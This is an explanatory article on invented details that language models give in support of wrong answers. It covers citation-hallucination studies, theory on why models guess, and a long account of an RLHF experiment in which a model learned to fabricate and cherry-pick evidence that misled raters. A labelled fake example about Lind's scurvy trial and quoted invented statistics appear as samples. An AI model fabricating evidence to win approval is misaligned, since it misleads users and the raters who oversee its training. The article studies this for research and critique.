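# Fabricated specifics: invented details that language models give in support of wrong answers

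## What a fabricated specific is, and how raters' approval trains a model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting which words are likely to come next. Some of what they write is false, which researchers call hallucination. Models often support a false answer with details such as a percentage, an expert's name, a quotation, or a journal article with volume and page numbers. A fabricated specific is a concrete supporting detail that the model has made up. It looks like something a reader could check, but the check would fail.

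*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) describes a model that gave the interval between departures as 20 to 30 minutes, though its data showed one every 60 minutes. The model then listed an extra departure time that was not in the data, possibly to justify the answer it had already given. In another case, Claude 4.5 Sonnet listed a restaurant as closed on Thursdays, though the data showed it open, and so left it off the list of places to eat.

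How often models invent details, how convincing those details are, and how often people catch them are separate questions. A training method could halve the number of invented details and make the remaining ones much harder to spot.

### Kinds and conditions

Most fabricated specifics are statistics, names, dates, quotations, references or mechanisms (accounts of how one thing causes another). A reader can usually check a date or a name with one lookup, but checking a quotation requires the full text of its supposed source. Any part of a reference (authors, title, journal, year or identifier) can be wrong while the rest are right, so each needs checking. There is no register of mechanisms, so only someone who knows the subject can judge one.

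A detail of any kind can be wrong in three ways. It may be wholly invented, with nothing real that corresponds to it. It may be altered, so that it is recognisably close to something real but part of it has changed. Or it may be misattributed, meaning that the detail is real but the answer ties it to the wrong source, person or event. These labels describe how the output differs from the record. They do not show what went on inside the model or whether it misled anyone on purpose.

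James Lind, a Scottish naval surgeon, gave each of six pairs of sailors with scurvy a different treatment. Suppose someone asks which treatment worked best. The correct answer is oranges and lemons. The wrong answer below is made up for illustration.

> Vinegar worked best. Lind ran the trial aboard HMS Salisbury in 1757, and 83 per cent of the sailors who took vinegar recovered within a week. The acid tightens the small blood vessels of the gums, which stops the bleeding. A fellow surgeon, Josiah Pellowe, repeated the trial with the same result. Lind called vinegar "the most effectual remedy for this distemper at sea", and he first published the findings in his *Essay on the Most Effectual Means of Preserving the Health of Seamen* (1757).

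| Detail | Kind | Condition | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1757, for the trial | Date | Altered | The trial took place in 1747. |
| 83 per cent recovered | Statistic | Wholly invented | Only two sailors took vinegar, so the figure is impossible. |
| Acid tightens the blood vessels | Mechanism | Wholly invented | Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, and vinegar has next to none. |
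| Josiah Pellowe | Name | Wholly invented | There was no such surgeon and no such repeat of the trial. |
| "the most effectual remedy…" | Quotation | Altered | Lind wrote nearly these words about oranges and lemons. |
| The *Essay* | Reference | Misattributed | The book is real and by Lind, but he had already published the trial in 1753, in *A Treatise of the Scurvy*. |

The false date and the wrong book agree with each other, and both appear alongside true details such as Lind's name and his ship, so a reader who looked up only the ship would be reassured.

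The same conditions also occur in longer texts. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared an AI-written autobiography with the documented life of its subject and listed nine recurring false premises. Some were invented, such as children and a car crash. Others misattributed facts, for instance about the subject's medical treatment. One of the nine, a finding about education, was reversed on review, so even a comparison with good records can produce errors.

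Counts of the conditions exist mainly for references, because these are easy to look up in databases, and the counts disagree. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified by hand 100 AI-made citations that had got through review into papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. He found that 66 were total fabrications and 27 mixed real and false parts. One of the mixtures names nine engineers who did publish together in 2020, but gives a title they never used. Four more citations had a working identifier that led to an unrelated paper, and 29 of the others had this fault along with another. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) ran an automated check on the same 100 citations and labelled 66 as likely hallucinated and 28 as partial. The totals match well, though nobody has shown that the two methods sorted each citation the same way.

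Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found nearly the opposite in 69,557 references that ten commercial models produced on request. Of the references that failed his database check, only 6.0 per cent bore no detectable resemblance to a real publication, 31 per cent were near misses, and 58.3 per cent were probably real papers that fell just short of the matching threshold. Excluding that last group, about three quarters of the rest were near misses and one in seven was invented outright (calculated from his figures).

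Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. Naser's matching score rests mostly on shared title words, and an invented title built from a field's usual vocabulary will share words with some real title. Ansari worked alone, with citations from one conference that a detection company had already flagged. Neither ratio should be treated as a general fact about language models.

A study's definition of fabrication matters as much as its sample. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, counts a title as hallucinated if a single technical term has changed. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, counts a reference only if it contains verifiably fabricated information, so a missing author or venue is not enough. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy built for training detection models, separates wrongly recalled facts from invented entities, and the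 date 1757 for Lind's trial would probably fall in the first class. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes invented citations as fabrication but real citations used out of context as "pragmatic distortion", meaning true material that misleads through its framing.

### How ratings become training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a popular way to turn a model that continues text into one that gives answers people like. It is the main kind of approval training, meaning any training whose reward is human approval or a prediction of it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe the standard procedure and run it on a small open model, so their study can serve as an example.

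The process starts with raters, who score model answers or pick the better of two. Wen and colleagues took one set of judgments from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt and choose between two models' replies. A second set contained ratings of single answers, each with a supporting argument.

People are too slow and costly to judge every answer that training produces, so developers next train a reward model to imitate them. Given a prompt and an answer, the reward model returns a number. With comparisons as data, developers usually fit the numbers so that they reproduce the raters' choices under this rule:

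P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that raters will prefer it about 73 per cent of the time.

The next stage is optimisation. The language model being trained, called the policy, generates answers, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the policy from drifting too far from where it started.

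If raters tend to approve answers with exact figures and named sources, the reward model will score such answers higher and the policy will produce more of them, whether or not the details are true. Raters who checked the details and marked down false ones would push the policy the other way. Wen and colleagues found that their raters accepted more wrong answers after RLHF than before.

### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

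Three quantities tend to get conflated in RLHF: whether the answer is correct (which Wen and colleagues write as R*), whether a rater approves it (R^human), and what the reward model predicts (R^train). The optimisation acts only on R^train. The vinegar answer scores zero for correctness, but a hurried rater might well approve it, and a reward model trained on hurried raters might score it highly.

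Wen and colleagues measured how far the three diverge in a second task, programming. Their raters judged programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, while the full benchmark has about 34 tests per problem. The researchers therefore built an automatic reward that checked only whether a program passed the two easiest tests, so a program that failed all the others could still get full marks. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

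The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct, shows how well raters catch errors. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are correct and 40 are wrong, and that raters approve 55 of the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 75 per cent, but the false positive rate is 50 per cent. Approval can rise because the model gets better or because its wrong answers get more convincing, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which has happened.

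### Rates by claim and by answer

If an answer makes 20 claims and 2 of them are invented, the fabrication rate is 10 per cent by claim but 100 per cent by answer, because the only answer counted contains an invention. Both figures are right, but either can badly mislead a reader who doesn't know whether it is a share of claims or of answers.

If a model writes longer answers, a larger share of them will contain a false claim, even if its individual claims are just as reliable. If each claim has a chance p of being false, independently of the others, an answer with n claims contains at least one false claim with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 10 per cent and n = 20, that is 88 per cent.

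Whether errors are counted by claim or by response can change which model looks better. OpenAI published a chart for its GPT-5 models that covers real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. It shows that 12.7 per cent of claims by the older model o3 were incorrect, compared with 12.9 per cent for GPT-4o. But 22.0 per cent of o3's responses had at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 20.6 per cent for GPT-4o. The response figures would be far higher if they included minor errors, since o3 averaged about nine claims per response, and independent errors at its rate would affect roughly 70 per cent of responses. The chart covers all kinds of factual error, not just fabricated specifics.

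The NeurIPS citations show the opposite distortion. They appeared in 53 of 4,841 scanned papers, or about 1 per cent. Assuming 40 references per paper, the 100 bad citations would make up about 0.05 per cent of all references. Rates also depend on the matching rule. Naser's strict rule counted 45.3 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's references as hallucinated, and his looser rule counted 16.7 per cent.

### QuALITY

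To test whether raters can tell a well-supported wrong answer from a right one, researchers need questions whose answers are known but hard to find in a hurry. QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset from New York University (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), has 6,737 such questions, all multiple-choice, on 381 English texts. The texts are mostly mid-century science fiction stories, along with magazine articles and other non-fiction, and average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each question has four options. For example, the options for a question about a character's greatest fear are disappointment, losing his mind, being lost and alone, and living forever.

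Freelance writers read a whole text and wrote ten questions on it. Three to five people then answered each question after reading the full text without a time limit. Their majority vote, together with the writer's own answer, determined the correct option. These readers also named the most tempting wrong option. Five other people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. If most of them got a question wrong, it went into the hard subset, which holds 3,360 questions, almost exactly half of the total. Writers' bonuses depended on hard questions, which gave them a reason to make the wrong options attractive. Picking the option that shares the most words with the text gives 26.6 per cent accuracy, barely better than guessing.

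The answer key is good but not perfect. Pang and colleagues gave a sample of questions to new readers with no time limit, and the readers' majority vote matched the key 93.5 per cent of the time overall and 89.1 per cent of the time on the hard subset.

Wen and colleagues cut each question down to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, so guessing would be right half the time. Their model had to pick an option and write an argument for it. Only the choice of option counted towards correctness, regardless of whether the details in the argument were accurate. In one example, the model picked the wrong option on a question about open-access publishing and supported it with economic figures, including a gain to Australia's GDP of $25.8 million a year. Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing.

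The evidence for any answer is in the text, so a rater can in principle catch an invented quotation or figure by checking. Often only part of the text is needed. Readers without a time limit judged that only about a quarter of the hard questions needed a third or more of the text. *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark that reused 202 of the questions after correcting or deleting faulty ones, found that extracted paragraphs were enough to solve most of them. For a rater with a time limit, the hard part is finding the right paragraph among 5,000 tokens.

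## Why language models invent details when they lack the fact

Language models start to develop the tendency to invent details in pretraining, before any training on human approval. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Most texts continue with a date after a phrase such as "was born on", so the model learns to expect a date there. It can learn the right date only from text about the person in question, because a name gives no clue to a birthday. If that text is missing, the model still gives nearly all its probability to dates, but spreads it over many of them. Whichever date it writes has the same form as the real dates in its training text.

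Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation and got three different titles, each with its own year and university. All three titles suit a machine-learning researcher, but none of the titles or years is correct.

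When a language model lacks a rare fact, it can give a common, closely related one instead. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes a prompt about Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur who seldom appears in training text. The model answered with Elon Musk, whose name appears far more often alongside the same attributes.

### The lower bound on errors

Kalai and his colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that a language model would make things up even if its training text were free of errors. Their proof relates writing true statements to the easier task of recognising them.

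Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can serve as the judge: it marks a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. The proof shows that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability of the statements above the threshold under the model and under its training text. Both corrections are usually small for a pretrained model, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right and pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

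For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The judge therefore marks every date invalid, including the true one. True statements make up half the test, so the judge's error rate is 50 per cent, and δ is zero because nothing passes the threshold. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73 per cent, when the model writes an answer. Picking a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.73 per cent.

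For a class of facts, the bound depends on the share that appear exactly once in the training text. This uses an idea of Alan Turing's. If many of the species in a naturalist's collection have turned up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all. Similarly, the share of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing from the text. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The errors are likely to be in dates that appear only in one obituary, not in ones that many texts repeat, such as Einstein's. The theorem subtracts a correction for sample size from this bound, which is about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion (calculated from the formula).

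A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound, because such a model differs greatly from its training text and so has a large δ. The bound therefore applies to models that imitate their training text closely, and later training can reduce errors by moving a model away from that text. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable.

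References fit the theory poorly. A published article usually appears in many places, such as journal pages, reference lists and the author's own website, so few references should appear only once. Yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the work, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less accurately than a database does. That could explain the near misses that Naser found, since an imperfectly stored reference would produce them. It is a weaker explanation for the total fabrications in Ansari's sample.

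Kalai and colleagues report that a 2026 empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the wider theory's link between one-off facts and hallucination. However, *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework behind the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, counts any statement that the source documents could contain as a fact, whether or not it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate only when it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, not when it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The later papers do separate valid statements from errors, but they assume that the training text contains no errors. Real training text does contain errors, so real error rates should be higher than the bound.

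### Guessing against abstaining

Developers could use later training to teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think developers do too little of this because of how the field scores models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday, and a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores 1/365 of a point on average. Over 365 such questions, a model that guesses gets about one right and 364 wrong, and on average it still outscores a model that always abstains.

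If a wrong answer loses L points and a guess has probability p of being right, the guess scores p − (1 − p) × L on average. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above | Average score of a birthday guess | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.003 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.995 | 0 |
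| 3 | 75% | −2.99 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.97 | 0 |

Even a penalty of 1/364 of a point would wipe out the gain from guessing a birthday.

The same scoring favours exact answers. "Some time in autumn" is true of Kalai's birthday, but it would get no credit if the answer key gives a date, while "30 September" has a chance of being marked correct. Kalai and colleagues compare this with students who bluff in written exams.

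The scoring method can have a large effect on how models rank. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead, but with one point off for each error, o4-mini scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that there was no penalty and that it should make its best guess, its accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent, slightly above o4-mini's, and its errors rose to 76.7 per cent.

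Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even its scale may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains some hallucinations. They also tested a simple remedy in which four models answered every question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This catches many inventions because they tend to change from one attempt to the next. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28 to 9 per cent (calculated from its scores), but its accuracy also fell, from 71 to 61 per cent, which would lower its place on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. When the researchers wrote the scoring rule into each question, the remedy raised the scores of all four models at every penalty for wrong answers they tried.

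This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing by released models comes from it, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on a small scale in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model; that is, they continued its training on a narrower set of examples. In one experiment they used reinforcement learning on exam questions with four options and a fifth to abstain. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3.

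A random guess had a 25% chance of gaining 2 points and a 75% chance of losing 3, so it scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. When the model also lost 3 points for abstaining, guessing was the better choice, and the model increasingly guessed at random as the questions became less familiar. When it lost no points for abstaining, it increasingly abstained instead. On familiar questions, both versions of the model favoured the right answer. Kang and colleagues measured familiarity by how well the model had handled a question before fine-tuning.

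Kang and colleagues argue that when a fine-tuning example calls for a fact the model did not learn in pretraining, the model can still reduce its training error by learning what sort of answer such questions tend to have. They call this a "blind guess" and argue that the model falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

To test this, they fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions, giving B as the answer to half of the unfamiliar ones and C to the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was. With short trivia questions, they replaced the answers to the unfamiliar examples with "I don't know", and the model learned to give that answer to new questions that were unfamiliar. A comparison model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned regardless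 of familiarity, and the model's own abstentions did not depend on familiarity either. So which training questions had "I don't know" as the answer mattered more than how many did.

People who write example answers can look things up, and a good example biography of a minor figure will contain exact dates and places. A model that never stored those facts may learn only that such biographies contain exact dates and places. Kang and colleagues give an example in which fine-tuning on biographies with details the model may not know led it to write detailed biographies with errors, while leaving those details out led to shorter ones with fewer errors.

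Reward models have the same weakness. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar examples in the training data were correct answers, the model generally rated unfamiliar answers as correct, including false ones. During reinforcement learning, such a model would reward invented details because it could not assess them. Kang and colleagues found that such overestimates do more harm than underestimates.

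The experiments used one small model, and later results were more mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucinations at first and increased them only later.

### The familiarity signal

In a 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic looked for the point inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku where it either answers or declines. They traced how the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, affect one another.

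Researchers found that the model declines to answer by default. Features that are active whenever the model is replying as an assistant feed directly into features for being unable to answer, and features for names in general feed into features for unknown names. When the question mentions a familiar entity, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress this default and the model answers. By artificially switching these features on or off, the researchers could make the model act as though it had information it lacked, or as though it lacked information that it had.

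The signal fails when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku named the wrong paper for a researcher, and the study found some evidence that the familiar name had suppressed the refusal. This qualifies the statistical account, in which facts that appear rarely are the most vulnerable. The risk is greater when the rare fact is about a well-known person, because a question about an obscure person may well prompt a refusal.

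The study's methods satisfactorily explained only some of the behaviours its researchers examined, and they published the cases that worked. The researchers also leave open whether the signal reflects deeper self-knowledge or is just a guess based on the name. There is some support from another model, Google's small Gemma 2 2B. A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, reports that Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in that model and confirmed their effect by intervening on them, though only in English.

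Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten open models and found a different order of events. Just before a model wrote its first word, they took the score of the most likely word to begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely word to begin an abstention. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, this difference was higher for the answerable one about 81 per cent of the time on average, where chance would give 50. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

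Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of components, typically about 5 per cent of the total. Those in earlier layers make the model more likely to answer, and those in later layers make it less likely to, but often not by enough. A small classifier that used these components as input was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models at deciding whether to answer or abstain. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

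Their data don't fully support that conclusion. Their questions either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the information needed. None tested the birthday case, in which an answer exists but the model never stored it. No one has yet reconciled the early push towards answering in these models with the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Why the detail fits the answer

These accounts explain why a model produces a date or a title when it can't recall one, but they do much less to explain why an invented detail supports the particular wrong answer it accompanies. In the vinegar example, the false date and the wrong book supported each other. The theorem about one-off facts assumes that each fact is independent of the others. Kang and colleagues define the blind guess as the same for every unfamiliar question, so that guess can supply a detail of the usual kind but cannot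 fit it to an argument. The familiarity signal affects whether the model answers but does not determine what it writes.

Language models may invent details partly because they predict each word based on what they have already written. After "Vinegar worked best", likely continuations include reasons why vinegar worked, because people often follow such a claim with reasons. An early mistake can therefore lead to more mistakes, an effect researchers call snowballing.

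A model can also invent evidence to fit a conclusion it already has. In another of its case studies, the Transformer Circuits Thread describes Claude 3.5 Haiku starting from a target answer and working backwards to make up an intermediate value that would lead to it, although the value appeared before the answer in the text. A single case can't show how common this is. Neither mechanism explains why a model's invented evidence would become more convincing to people over the course of training, which would require a reward for convincing them.

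## Testing whether approval training teaches fabricated evidence: the QuALITY experiment

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model to win human approval makes its invented evidence more convincing. They trained a small model on predictions of raters' approval, then paid people to judge its answers from before and after the training. They were looking for "unintended sophistry", their term for a model getting better at making wrong answers look right although nobody set out to teach it to mislead. They presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In 2026, the conference's blog track published a critique by three researchers who had examined the training code and found problems that the paper does not mention.

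### Training the model

Wen and colleagues started with the base version of Llama 2 7B, which continues text but has had no training in answering questions. They fine-tuned it on 531 examples in which human debaters had picked an answer to a QuALITY question and argued for it. This taught the model the format of naming the right option and then defending it, often with passages marked as quotations from the text. This fine-tuned version is the "initial model".

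Next they built two reward models. The task-specific one predicted whether a person would accept a given argument for a given answer to a QuALITY question. Its 8,525 training examples came from Khan and colleagues' earlier study of debate, in which judges had no time limit. People wrote some of the arguments and GPT-4 wrote the others. The general reward model was trained on 38,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons covering many subjects.

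Wen and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on the initial model twice, once with each reward model, to produce two "trained models". Both runs rewarded predicted approval, and neither reward model had the answer key.

### How people judged the answers

Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers as raters and kept 35, dropping those who did badly on ten practice arguments, particularly those who simply agreed with the model. The 35 were all native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They were probably more careful than the anonymous users who rate answers on a public website.

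Each rater saw a question, its two options, the full passage, and one model's answer and its argument for that answer. They had three minutes to judge which option was correct on a five-point scale from certain of A to certain of B, with "not sure" in the middle. Wen and colleagues counted an answer as approved only if the rater leaned towards it, so "not sure" counted as a rejection. Raters earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 otherwise. They did not know which version of the model had written an argument, and no rater saw the same question twice.

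Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions. They chose 200 of them so that the initial and trained models were either both right or both wrong, and balanced the two groups. They calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong. Each question had just one wrong option, so both models argued for the same wrong answer, and any difference in how often raters accepted it should come from the arguments. If the two groups were the same size, this comparison uses about 100 questions per run.

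### Results

| Measure | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Raters' overall error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Change in overall approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Raters whose own error rate rose | 71% | 76% |

The correctness of the model's answers barely changed in either run. Before training, raters accepted fewer than half of the wrong answers in the comparison, and afterwards they accepted about two thirds. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, even though they had the passage.

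Approval rose by much less than the false positive rate, but it is an average over all the questions, right answers included.

Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible raters had driven the averages, and whether raters had put less effort into judging the trained models' answers. Most raters got worse, and the increase in errors was statistically significant in both runs. Raters used the full three minutes on answers from models both before and after training. They were also more often completely confident when they accepted a wrong answer from a trained model than from the same model before training. The confidence labels need some caution, because the researchers had discouraged raters from answering "not sure".

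The increase might also have come from reinforcement learning in general and had little to do with the reward. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained another version that was rewarded only when it picked the correct option. Raters judged its answers on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up, while approval and the false positive rate rose far less than they had with the reward models. Raters mostly found the arguments unconvincing and chose "not sure".

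This control makes it likely that the reward caused the effect, but it changed two things at once. The perfect reward did not depend on the argument, so training did not encourage the model to argue well. Wen and colleagues did not try rewarding correct answers and good arguments together, which is closer to what a developer would want.

### Fabrication before and after training

The paper's detailed analysis says that the initial model and the trained models all tended to fabricate evidence. Raters found the trained models' fabrications more convincing, whereas the initial model's were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer. The introduction could be misread as claiming that RLHF started the habit, because it says that models "learn to" defend wrong answers by cherry-picking or fabricating evidence.

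Wen and colleagues don't report what share of arguments contained an invented quotation or figure, before or after training, or how many of the wrong answers that raters accepted contained one. They measured features of the output, such as code complexity, for the programming task, but for question answering they present selected pairs of arguments and the raters' written reasons. The paper therefore doesn't show whether the fabrication rate rose, fell or stayed the same.

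In one of these pairs, about a disguised character called Park, both models invented evidence for the same wrong option. The rater of the initial model's argument wrote that its evidence did not support the answer, while the rater of the trained model's argument wrote that it "directly states that Park's disguise was so good". The second rater accepted this claim, although a direct statement is in principle easy to look up. In another pair, a rater described the initial model's evidence as partly nonsense and partly support for the other option, while a rater found the trained model's evidence convincing.

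Inventing evidence was one of several skills that improved with training, and cherry-picking was another. For example, both models wrongly answered that some rulers called the Belphins are aliens rather than robots. The initial model quoted a character who says that everybody is happy, and a rater saw that this was irrelevant. The trained model used lines about the stars, and a rater thought that it had provided the evidence needed. Cherry-picked text can be harder to catch than invented text, because a rater who looks it up will find it in the passage.

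The trained models also contradicted themselves less. The initial model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. The trained models' reasoning errors were subtler too. On a question about academic journals, the trained model left out the supporting evidence that could have exposed a false step in its argument, so training did not always add detail.

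All of these changes contribute to the rise of about 24 points in the false positive rate. The paper supports the claim that wrong answers became more convincing, and it gives examples in which better fabrications were part of the reason. It doesn't break down the rise by cause, so it can't show how much came from fabricated specifics.

### The open-access quotations

The paper's main example of invented statistics comes from a question about what redirecting funds towards open-access journals, which are free to read online, could do. The correct option is that it could improve the publications overall, but both the initial and the trained model chose the wrong one, that publishers would have more money. The initial model argued for this in general terms, without figures. The trained model supported it with two passages marked as quotations, both full of numbers. Wen and colleagues write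 that the model "fabricates statistical evidence" here.

The source text appears to be a chapter on economics in *Open Access* (2012) by Peter Suber, an advocate of open access. When checked against the chapter, only one of the two quotations fits the description.

| What the trained model quoted | What the chapter contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers concede that open access is better for research but say that we can't pay for it. A 2006 study by John Houghton and Peter Sheehan found that it would add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy and $16 billion to the US economy. | The chapter opens with this passage, almost word for word, including both figures. | Genuine |
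| In 2008, Robert Kiley and colleagues estimated that open-access publishing would raise Australia's GDP by $25.8 million a year, or 0.03 per cent. | The chapter mentions no Kiley and no effect on Australia's GDP. It describes a later study of Australia, which found that the benefits were 51 times the costs. | Invented, apart from the country |
| The Australian government spent $10.3 billion on research and development in 2008. | The chapter has no such sentence. | Invented as a quotation, whether or not the figure is right |

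Houghton and Sheehan's study is also real. Open Access News' *More on the Houghton/Sheehan analysis* (2006) includes an excerpt with the assumptions in the model's quotation, that research spending brings social returns of 50 per cent and that open access increases access and efficiency by 5 per cent. The excerpt gives a gain of $3 billion for Germany.

A reader can tell that the invented figures are wrong without consulting a source. If $25.8 million were 0.03 per cent of Australia's GDP, its GDP would be $86 billion, but in 2008 it was around a trillion dollars. The model's numbers would also mean that the government was spending 12 per cent of GDP on research.

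Some of the statistics that persuaded the rater were genuine, but none supported the answer, because a gain to the British or American economy is not a gain to publishers. The passage that answers the question comes about twelve pages into the chapter. There, Suber argues that supporting open-access journals requires only redirecting money that libraries and others already spend on subscriptions. He lists more readers, citations and submissions, and higher quality, as benefits for publishers. He also expects the system to save money because it would no longer pay for conventional publishers' very high profit margins.

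A program that searched the passage for each quotation would have flagged the invented one about Australia but passed the one about Houghton and Sheehan, which is real but irrelevant. The example also shows that judging fabrication by eye can go wrong, because Wen and colleagues labeled a block of text as fabricated even though its first half comes from the book.

### Problems in the training code

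The faithful quotation came from the opening of the chapter, but the answer to the question was many pages later. The likely reason is in the training code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) describe how they planned to build on the experiment but ended up auditing it. A longer copy of their post on GreaterWrong gives more of the figures and includes a reply from the original authors.

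They first repeated the run with the general reward model, and again the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter to nearly every question. Depending on the run, about 98 per cent of the answers were A, or about 98 per cent were B. The initial model that Wen and colleagues had released also favoured one letter, answering B 88.5 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues had not been aware of this.

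The cause was probably that the model saw very little of each text. The code cut every passage to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, but the code kept less than an eighth of that. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and cut versions of each text and asked whether the cut version still had enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6 per cent of the cut texts in the training set and 86.4 per cent in the validation set did not. GPT-4o is not a perfect judge, but given the full text it chose the right answer 95 per cent of the time on the training set and 92 per cent on the validation set.

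This left correctness little room to improve. Suppose that 88 of every 100 questions can't be answered from the cut text, and that a guess is right half the time. A model that reads the cut text perfectly would get the other 12 right and guess correctly on 44 of the 88, for a total of 56 per cent. Chandna and colleagues put the original model's accuracy at about 52 per cent before training and 50 per cent after. The finding that correctness barely changed is therefore weak evidence about RLHF, because almost any reward would have produced it.

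Wen and colleagues' control fits this account less well, since correctness did rise when the reward was perfect. Neither team has explained the gain, which could have come from the minority of questions that the model could still answer, or from clues in the wording of the options.

The reward models had even less information than the policy. They received the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but none of the passage. The paper's summary of its training data is consistent with this, since it does not list the passage among the inputs. Without the passage, a reward model cannot tell a real quotation from an invented one and can only score how good the argument sounds.

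For most questions, then, the policy would be right about half the time whatever it wrote, and the reward model could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The main way to earn a higher score was to write a better-sounding argument. The prompt also told the policy to answer before explaining, so it had to support a letter it had already chosen, often the same letter it chose for all the other questions. The reward favored the arguments that sounded best, which helps explain how invented evidence can become more convincing during training.

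### The corrected run and its ablation

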